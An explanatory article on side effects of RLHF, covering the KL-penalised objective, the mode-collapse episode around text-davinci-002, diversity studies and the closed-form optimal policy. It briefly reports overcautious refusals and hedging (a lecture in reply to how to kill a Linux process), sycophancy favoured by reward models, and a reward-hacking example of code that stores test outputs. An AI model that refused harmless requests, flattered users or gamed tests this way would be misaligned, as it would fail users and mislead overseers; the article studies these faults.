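# Side effects of RLHF that do not come from exploited evaluators

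## What does it mean for a side effect not to come from an exploited evaluator?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model further, after its main training, so that it scores well on a measure learned from human judgements of its outputs. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in 2022 with ChatGPT, and is still one of several stages in training chat models.

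RLHF has side effects. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects reports that RLHF makes a model's samples less varied, that it made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, and that models trained this way express a narrow range of political views. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists hedging and needless refusals among the familiar faults of early chat models.

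People usually blame the side effects of RLHF on the evaluator, which is whatever scores outputs during training, whether human raters, a reward model trained on their choices, an AI judge or an automatic checker. An evaluator is exploited when it gives high scores to outputs that don't deserve them and training moves the model toward producing such outputs. For instance, if raters like a confident tone, the model may end up sounding confident whether or not it is right. This explains some side effects well, but other parts of the training run can also cause them, even when every score is correct.

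### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model imitates text well but answers questions badly. Lambert gives an example from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and some calendar facts about 2009. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the training goal is to capture the statistics of text, while the user wants something done.

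The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The training calculation stays the same, and only the text changes. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard procedure.

Raters then read two or more replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers mostly prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because comparisons take less effort and are more consistent, and because ranking four replies yields six pairs. Raters still disagree a good deal. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known projects.

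The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to put out a single number, r. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A gap of zero means that A wins 50% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

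Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, and writing π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, the goal is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model has moved from it. KL is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β permits more movement.

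A small advantage in score can justify a large change in behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the first one 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% produces a divergence of 0.83. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.083 points of reward, so the change is better than leaving it at 20% once the first answer scores about 0.14 higher than the second.

Developers use the penalty because without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsense that scores well. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), an overview of these methods, adds that the penalty preserves variety by keeping probability from concentrating on a few top-scoring answers. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats the procedure as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences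 as the evidence. That would explain why the trained model keeps many of the pretrained model's habits, good and bad.

### Two variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. For each pair of a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimizes

−log σ( β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β·log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] )

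The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. DPO still has an evaluator, because raters chose the preferred answers and their mistakes affect training. But in DPO's basic form, the answers come from a fixed collection rather than from the model being trained, so the choice of data affects the result more.

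Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the more useful comparison because it comes close to removing evaluator error by replacing human judgement with an automatic check. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training famous, and developers now use it heavily for mathematics and programming.

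The check is not quite perfect. Lambert's example for code tests a Fibonacci function at the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and a program that only stored the three correct outputs would pass. But a test for whether the answer is 77 doesn't reward flattery or length. If a model trained on such rewards still loses variety or calibration, rater bias cannot be the reason.

Applying such a finding from RLVR to RLHF requires further argument because the training setups differ. RLVR's rewards are binary, so all correct answers tie, whereas a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Lambert reports that many teams building reasoning models dropped the KL penalty, partly because correctness checks are harder to exploit and partly to let the model explore. RLVR also runs over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. If a model narrows in an RLVR run without a KL penalty, this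 shows that correct scoring does not prevent narrowing, but not that an RLHF run with the penalty would narrow as much or through the same mechanism.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over possible outputs. The formula is −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each output. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. If one answer is certain, entropy is zero.

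Output diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or position taken. It is related to entropy, but a model that recommends the same restaurant in a hundred different phrasings has high entropy over its words and almost no diversity in what it recommends. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of many acceptable answers. For example, a model asked fifty times for a cat's name might answer "Luna" forty-eight times.

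Calibration is agreement between the confidence that a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right. The confidence can be a probability inside the model or a figure that the model writes out. The common summary statistic is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here is an invented model on 100 questions:

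| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 13 points, all of it overconfidence. A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. This model got 68 questions right, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had given every answer 68% confidence.

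Finally, hedging covers qualified, evasive or refusing answers where a direct one was possible and harmless. It does not include qualifications that reflect real doubt. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth, even though its replies are then less varied. A loss of diversity therefore needs a further argument before it counts as damage. For some requests, people care about the spread of answers itself, and Casper and colleagues mention gender balance as an example.

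### Four places where a side effect can start

The familiar kind of side effect comes from evaluator error. For example, a hurried rater picks the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chat model learns to pad its replies. The training signal, meaning the scores or preferences that the evaluator supplies, was wrong, and the model followed it.

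Researchers often analyse RLHF by identifying what the evaluator rewards by mistake and expecting the model to drift toward it. This approach works well for sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, agreeing replies scored higher on average than correcting ones. They then had a model draw several replies per prompt and kept the top-scoring one. Drawing more replies made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction.

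This evidence is about as clean as this kind of evidence gets, since the selection procedure stayed fixed and the direction of the drift followed the reward. But it comes from picking the best of several replies, which is not training. For training itself, Shapira and colleagues offer one comparison, in which a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor. It is less clear how well the practice works for lost variety or lost calibration. Lambert calls it an open research question which errors in the process lead to which of the familiar faults.

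A side effect can also come from the form of the objective. Suppose a user asks for a joke, the evaluator scores jokes perfectly, and one joke is slightly funnier than the rest. The average score is highest when the model tells that joke every time, because E[r(y)] does not reward variety. The KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model's distribution, but how strongly depends on β.

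The KL penalty may introduce its own distortion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compares a trained model's choice between two answers with the reward model's preference between them. If the reference model gave an answer less than half the probability, the trained model gives it less than the reward model's preference would warrant. If the reference model gave it no probability, no reward can bring it back, an extreme the paper calls preference collapse. According to the paper, replacing KL with another divergence does not fix this. This is compatible with the claim in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that the penalty protects variety, because the two claims use different baselines. The penalty preserves more variety than training without one, but it also carries over the reference model's imbalances, which can pull the trained model away from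 the proportions in which people prefer the answers. Whether a model should match those proportions depends on the question. Perhaps it should for a choice of dessert, but for the boiling point of water, nobody wants the model to give the minority answer as often as the minority prefers it.

The update rule, which uses scores from a limited number of samples to change the model in small steps, can also cause side effects. Suppose a maths problem can be solved equally well by algebra or by drawing a graph, and both solutions earn a reward of 1. If the first batch happens to contain more algebra, the update makes algebra more likely, so the next batch is likely to contain even more of it. The model can eventually stop drawing graphs even though they never scored lower.

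Clipping, which PPO and the related GRPO use to limit how far one update may change a token's probability, can further favor tokens that are already likely. If the limit is a fifth of the token's current probability in either direction, one update can raise a token from 1% to about 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%. Lambert describes a variant, DAPO, that raises the upper limit so that rarely used tokens can gain more.

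The fourth place is the data mixture, meaning the kinds, sources and proportions of examples and prompts used in fine-tuning. For example, a company might add thousands of polite refusals to its SFT set, many of them replies to prompts containing the word "kill", but hardly any examples of harmless uses of that word. A customer who then asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, might get a lecture on harming living beings. Lambert reproduces a very similar exchange from the period of Llama 2's chat models. He argues that blaming the training method for such failures is inaccurate, because the developers' data curation guidelines determine the balance between safety and everything else. He also points to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, which is not part of training.

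Raters' choices are also data, so we need a rule for separating data from the evaluator. The scores and preferences attached to answers belong to the training signal, while the choice of prompts and example answers, and how many of each to include, belongs to the mixture. Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't score answers during training, so a fault learned there can't come from exploiting a score, even though someone picked the examples.

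### The perfect-evaluator test

To tell these side effects apart, we can ask whether each would remain if the evaluator made no mistakes. If it would, exploitation is not needed to explain it. The repeated joke would remain, but sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues measured it would not, because an evaluator that always scored a true correction above a false agreement would push the model away from sycophancy.

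The idea has precedents. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy (the model that acts). They place mode collapse in the policy group, among failures that can occur even when the learned reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Chaudhari and colleagues define an "oracular reward", a function that scores each pair of prompt and answer exactly as people's underlying preferences imply. They write that a model maximizing it would accurately reflect those preferences.

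This last claim is too generous when it comes to variety. A function that scores one answer at a time cannot detect that the last fifty answers were identical. A thousand copies of an excellent poem earn the same average score as a thousand different, equally good poems. The fault lies in the form of the objective, which only adds up individual scores. Someone could call this a defect of the evaluator, but none of the individual scores is wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues partly concede this when they list diverse output among the cases where a fixed score for each answer is limiting.

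No one has a reward that is always right for ordinary conversation, so researchers can only approximate the test. They either train on tasks with checkable answers or use a mathematical model that takes the reward as given and work out the effects of the rest of the process.

The test also has a limit, which shows up when a harmless bias gets amplified. Take an assistant that can open a reply with "Certainly!" or with "Of course", and suppose its reference model uses each half the time. Raters like "Certainly!" very slightly more and choose it 52.5% of the time when all else is equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula that is a reward gap of 0.1. The objective is at its maximum when the odds between two answers have grown by a factor of e^(gap/β), so the outcome depends heavily on β:

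| β | Share of replies opening with "Certainly!" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |

If the raters had no slight preference for one greeting, the split would stay at 50–50 for every β, so by this test the side effect comes from the evaluator. If they keep that preference and β is set to 1, the model only reproduces the raters' own split, so by the same test the side effect comes from the objective. Producing the 99.3% takes both the raters' preference and the objective. It is also doubtful that the evaluator made a mistake, since raters can sincerely prefer one greeting to another, and a flawless evaluator would report that preference.

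Shapira and colleagues likewise find that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward toward sycophancy but does not create one. In their analysis, the effect also depends on the starting model. When optimization is weak, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agreeing answers before reinforcement learning, so a biased reward has little effect on a model that almost never agreed with false claims.

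In mixed cases like these, the test's yes-or-no result is less useful than the sizes of the effects. An auditor who found a 52.5% preference for "Certainly!" in the rating data would have found a real cause, but would have had little reason to expect a model that says it almost every time.

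## How was mode collapse first noticed, and why was its cause misread?

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators. A November 2022 forum post popularised its use for language models. Its author attributed the strange behaviour of one OpenAI model to RLHF, but soon learned that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

### Near-certain answers to open questions

In 2022 OpenAI offered developers several versions of GPT-3. The original, davinci, was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. A later version, text-davinci-002, followed instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compared the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes the pseudonymous janus as an employee of Conjecture, an AI alignment startup.

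When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there was no one answer and each individual had to decide. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Replies from davinci varied far more.

At first janus suspected that the model had learned a diplomatic template for controversial questions from its fine-tuning examples. Then the same thing happened with a story prompt, a "greentext" (a clipped first-person format from the message board 4chan) about a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In one continuation after another, the lawyer left just as the plot got going. The fine-tuning data probably contained very little like this.

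The best-known example is a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each number just under 1%. The base model came fairly close, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other wordings, its favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%, so it was much less certain about numbers than about bugs. When the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. But when janus disguised the request as a Python programming session, the distribution became fairly flat, so the model could still spread its guesses.

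As janus noted, training seems unlikely to have directly rewarded this bias. Raters are unlikely to have preferred 97, so an auditor who looked only at what raters reward by mistake would probably not have predicted it.

Some people suggested that text-davinci-002 was only behaving like a base model at a low temperature. Temperature, T, is a setting for sampling. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so a T above 1 evens out the distribution. If that were the whole story, turning T up should have restored the variety. At 1.4, janus saw little change. At 1.9 the text broke down into word salad, though it stayed close to the usual answer until the first stray token. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives its favourite token 99.89%, one sensible alternative 0.1%, and 10,000 nonsense tokens 0.01%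 between them:

| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 97.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 1.9 | 60.9% | 1.6% | 37.5% |

The nonsense tokens gain much faster than the sensible alternative because there are so many of them.

In the last experiment, janus tested how stable the model's answer was by inserting an odd sentence into the reply about bugs and letting the model continue from there. The continuation reflected the new sentence for a while, then ended with exactly the same closing sentence as before. Most small edits had this result, and janus called such endpoints attractors.

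### The correction

RLHF seemed a plausible cause of mode collapse because pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the data warrant, whereas reinforcement learning has a reputation for reducing entropy. OpenAI's research paper on InstructGPT described RLHF, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, so readers assumed that the API models were trained with RLHF. OpenAI mentioned in a side note that they used "a similar but slightly different training method", but almost nobody noticed. For months janus discussed odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them objected.

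Within two weeks of the post, several credible sources had told janus that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had made it by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on highly scored samples from other models. OpenAI's labellers had rated each of these samples 7 out of 7. The post now has a correction at the top, and its title no longer mentions RLHF.

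The observations were still valid after the correction, and they show that a model can evidently collapse without any reinforcement learning of its own. However, raters had chosen many of the fine-tuning examples, so their choices may still have contributed. The correction also did not establish where the samples came from. If an RLHF-trained model that favored 97 wrote some of them, fine-tuning could have copied that preference, and RLHF would then have caused the collapse indirectly.

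People still argue about whose fault the confusion was. In 2025 the forum post *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* accused OpenAI of misleading readers for ten months, from the January 2022 announcement until it published an index of its models that October. One commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it did little to correct the misunderstanding. The original poster asked for one example of someone who had read the documentation correctly during those months.

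### The same prompts on an RLHF model

OpenAI then released text-davinci-003, which Scale calls a true RLHF model, making a more direct test possible. In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with base models.

They used two of janus's prompts for random numbers, one a bare question and the other a chat with a friendly assistant. They added a request for a number "uniformly at random" and two prompts that imitated a Python session and a command line. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from the probabilities of the possible numbers. The API did not reveal the probability of every token, so some estimates had wide error bars.

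The collapse onto 97 did not reproduce in text-davinci-003. With the "uniformly at random" prompt, a base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researchers called this result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number in the right range. Across four prompts, they found that the base model did not generally have higher entropy.

The Conjecture researchers also tried the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci, using a part of the prompt that came before any mention of leaving. Somebody left in six of the first ten continuations, and three more got stuck repeating themselves. So the ending that had surprised janus was not unique to the fine-tuned model. The test is not quite fair, though, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.3, which makes any model's output more uniform.

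They attributed the difference to the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. They sketched a proof that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in entropy, but admitted that the constants might be too large for the bound to matter in practice. In the comments on the post, one of them recalled an Anthropic paper suggesting that the penalty might be irrelevant, which weakens their explanation.

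The researchers described themselves as "confident but not certain" and had not tried every prompt. They also pointed to lower entropy in RLHF models that developers had optimized too hard and in GPT-4, whose technical report appeared after they wrote the post. In the end, they claimed only that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people on the forum believed, and that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

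### Many wordings for one ending

One commenter was not persuaded, mainly because of poetry. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 kept producing rhymes when users asked for unrhymed verse. The commenter spent hours trying to write waka, a Japanese form, and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. In the commenter's experience, davinci was the most varied of the three davinci models and text-davinci-003 the least.

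These are one user's impressions, and that user later took back some early praise for GPT-4's poems. But other people had similar complaints. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, lists models that steer unrhymed poems toward rhyme or cannot produce random numbers, and attributes this to both RLHF and instruction tuning.

The commenter also made a good objection that measurements of next-token entropy can miss mode collapse. A model can vary its wording and still produce the same content, as with the restaurant recommended in a hundred phrasings. For example, one OpenAI model's stories all turned into wedding parties, but the entropy of each next token may have looked normal throughout.

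Suppose one model always tells the same story but picks evenly between two synonyms at ten points. The story then has 1,024 versions, and the entropy is 10 bits. A second model picks evenly between two completely different stories and always tells each in the same words. Its entropy is only 1 bit, though most readers would call it the more varied model.

A measure of semantic diversity is meant to compare what the outputs mean, usually by turning each text into an embedding and measuring the distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The commenter proposed this method, but one of the Conjecture researchers had already tried it and given up, because the embeddings of obviously similar continuations were far apart. Semantic measures therefore have errors of their own, and it makes sense to report them alongside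 entropy.

A later controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), measures the diversity of a model's token predictions separately from the diversity of its finished outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. The Conjecture result and the complaints about poetry may therefore both be right, since a model could spread its guesses over a hundred integers and still keep producing greeting-card verse.

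### The first controlled comparison

None of this work compared models whose training was fully known. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own summarisation models. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on summaries of Reddit posts, using the usual sequence of SFT, reward modelling and PPO and setting β to 0.05. They did the same with OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

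To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues used EAD for variety in short sequences of words, Sentence-BERT embeddings for variety in meaning, and a natural language inference (NLI) model for how far the summaries differ logically. They applied each measure both to repeated summaries of the same post and to single summaries of many different posts.

For repeated summaries of the same post the loss was large. They give exact scores only for OPT, and these are the averages for the 6.7-billion-parameter model:

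| Diversity for one post | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Logic (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 |

The smaller OPT models also lost most of their variety. LLaMA's outputs became much less varied in wording and meaning, but showed no meaningful difference on the logical measure.

This is much better evidence than the random numbers, because the PPO model was trained from the same SFT model it was compared with. In this setting, RLHF did narrow the output more than SFT had. This is consistent with the correction about text-davinci-002. Kirk and colleagues used summaries from an existing dataset for SFT, while OpenAI had included samples from earlier models in its SFT data, and fine-tuning on those samples might narrow a model more.

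Still, the result covers only one kind of task. In early experiments on general instruction-following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because these work best on texts of about a sentence and are distorted by the longer answers RLHF models tend to write. Low diversity also isn't necessarily a flaw in a summariser, because if a post has one main point, most good summaries should mention it.

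### Best-of-N against PPO

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, which Shapira and colleagues used in their work on sycophancy. The reward model picked the best of N summaries from the SFT model, which got no further training.

Comparing best-of-N with PPO helps separate the effects of the evaluator from those of the optimizer, because both methods can use the same reward model. If the reward model overrates summaries that open with the writer's age, for example, both methods will favour such summaries. If only PPO's output narrows, the reward model's bias cannot be the whole explanation, and something about how PPO optimizes the reward must contribute.

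Using LLaMA models, Kirk and colleagues compared one summary per post across many posts. PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than the SFT model's, while best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. The researchers concluded that the reward model alone could not explain PPO's loss of variety, and they believed this was the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike.

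They write that OPT showed the same trends, but their own figures support this only in part. Here are the averages of the three measures across different posts, with N set to 64:

| OPT model size (parameters) | SFT | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 350 million | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
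| 6.7 billion | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

PPO's outputs are clearly the least varied at the smallest model size, about as varied as best-of-64's at 2.7 billion parameters, and slightly more varied at 6.7 billion. The large losses of variety appear among repeated summaries of the same post, but there the main results compare PPO only with SFT. They leave out the comparison with best-of-64, which would best separate the evaluator's effect from the optimizer's.

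PPO can also shift the model's outputs further than best-of-N can. If the SFT model writes a certain summary 1% of the time, that summary has about a 15% chance of appearing in 16 draws, so best-of-16 cannot return it more often than that, however high its score. PPO has no such limit. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of only 0.14 between two summaries is enough, at the objective's maximum, to multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by about 16, and a gap of 0.28 multiplies them by about 256.

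The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the model that supplies the draws cannot exceed about 1.8. Kirk and colleagues plot the divergence of their PPO run on a scale that goes up to 15, so PPO probably moved several times as far. Some of PPO's extra narrowing may come from pushing harder on the same reward. If so, a milder PPO run might have kept more variety, and a best-of-N run with an enormous N might have lost more.

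When GPT-4 judged the LLaMA summaries, best-of-16 did better than PPO, and PPO did better than SFT. So, at least by GPT-4's judgement, PPO's extra movement did not make its summaries better than best-of-16's. A fairer test would set N and β so that both methods reached the same average reward, or the same divergence, and then compare repeated answers to one prompt.

Even that test would not show which part of PPO was responsible, because PPO differs from best-of-N in both its objective and its update rule. The reward model was also imperfect, agreeing with human choices between Reddit summaries 75.8% of the time. Using the same reward model in both methods keeps its errors constant, but PPO may still exploit them more thoroughly.

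Kirk and colleagues ran one experiment to examine PPO's inner workings, setting β to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 with LLaMA. A larger β should keep the model closer to its SFT starting point, whose outputs are varied, and the Conjecture researchers' explanation relied on the same reasoning. Higher values generally made the summaries worse, as one would expect, but also made repeated summaries of the same post less varied.

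That is the opposite of what the formula predicts. Most likely, something in the training procedure kept these runs from reaching the objective's maximum. Kirk and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation, and a single sweep on one 7-billion-parameter model can't settle the question. But the sweep does show that developers can't count on a larger penalty to restore variety.

### Guessing at hidden training

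All of these models are old, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current systems. The mistake about text-davinci-002 would be just as easy to make today with any model whose developer keeps its training secret. janus had good observations and a plausible mechanism, but no way to check whether that mechanism had operated in that model. The same outputs could have come from RLHF, from fine-tuning on narrow examples, or from fine-tuning on text generated by another model that had already collapsed.

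The Conjecture researchers first compared the newer models with davinci, until commenters told them that those models descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 could therefore come from pretraining. The researchers switched to code-davinci-002, but OpenAI was already withdrawing public access to it, and outsiders could not find out which samples had been used to train text-davinci-002.

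A model's history is even harder to trace when developers train on the outputs of each other's models. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that many developers train on text from ChatGPT, so a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits without any RLHF of its own. To assign a cause, researchers need the model from before and after the stage they suspect, along with the data used in that stage. Kirk and colleagues had these because they trained the models themselves. Later researchers could measure variety stage by stage in Olmo 3 because its developers released its data and intermediate versions.

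## Does the RLHF objective itself ask for less variety?

A trained model can lose variety because training didn't reach the RLHF objective's best solution, or because that solution is narrow. In the second case, a longer and more careful run would only bring the model closer to the narrow solution. We can check whether the best solution is narrow without training anything, because the RLHF objective has an exact solution.

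### The best model without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, only the average score counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model would then always give its highest-scoring answer, or any mix of the top answers if several tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation, where training for reward made text less varied and less fluent.

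Korbak and colleagues say this problem is separate from the problem of a badly specified reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and the model had tried every possible text during training, the best model would still give only one answer.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to want a model's whole distribution of outputs, though they grant there is a case that a translator needs only one good translation. The distribution shows how unsure the model is. The single most probable output is also often poor, so methods that take the rest of the distribution into account can do better.

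### The best model with a penalty

With the KL penalty included, the best model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π_ref(y) + β·log Z

Now put this expression in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

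E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the objective is highest only when π equals π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the same identity to argue that we should think of this kind of training as matching a target distribution.

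Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and gives the ratio between them:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

The odds between two answers therefore depend on the reference model's odds, the reward gap and β. DPO's loss comes from solving the ratio formula for the reward gap and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, so switching to DPO changes the training method but not the ideal result.

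Suppose a user asks for a short poem and the reference model has three acceptable ones to offer:

| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Poem 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | |
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
| Best model, β = 0.1 | 48.5% | 35.6% | 15.9% | 1.46 |
| Best model, β = 0.01 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 1.0% | 0.76 |
| Best model, β = 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0 |

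Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means raters choose poem 2 over poem 1 about 50.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the poems keep most of their variety. With β at 0.001, the model writes poem 2 practically every time, even if every score is correct.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an exact Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They credit this structure with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. But β determines how much the evidence counts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that raters prefer a to b, and dividing the rewards by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.05, this is like counting the same vote twenty times, so the posterior can be extremely narrow.

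### Reward gaps and β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual settings produce narrow solutions. They take two answers that are equally likely in the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100 (they give 2.6 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. In their view, a model that loses variety this way has optimized its objective correctly.

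That figure depends heavily on the setup. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their summarisers, where a gap of 0.1 gives odds of only about 7 to 1. But reward models often produce much larger gaps. In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training raised the average score from about 11 to about 15. With β at 0.05, a gap of one point gives odds of about 485 million to 1, although raters would pick the better answer only 73% of the time. So we can't call a value of β large or small until we know the scale of the rewards.

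The objective can also increase variety. If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, lowering β first brings the two closer together. They become equally likely when

r(b) − r(a) = β·log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]

For poems 1 and 2, this happens at a β of about 0.039. Below that value, poem 2 becomes more likely than poem 1, and the distribution soon narrows around it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one scored 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. They calculated that the higher-scoring answer should become the more likely one when β drops below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

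### When correct answers tie

If two answers have the same reward, the last term of the ratio formula is zero, so the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that training never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one, and that weakening the penalty does not change this.

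Suppose the reference model solves a maths problem by algebra 48.5% of the time and by drawing a graph 1.5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. With a small β, the wrong answers practically disappear, and the best model uses algebra 97% of the time and a graph 3% of the time. Both methods have become twice as common, so the objective hasn't narrowed the reference model's distribution over correct answers, although it hasn't widened it either.

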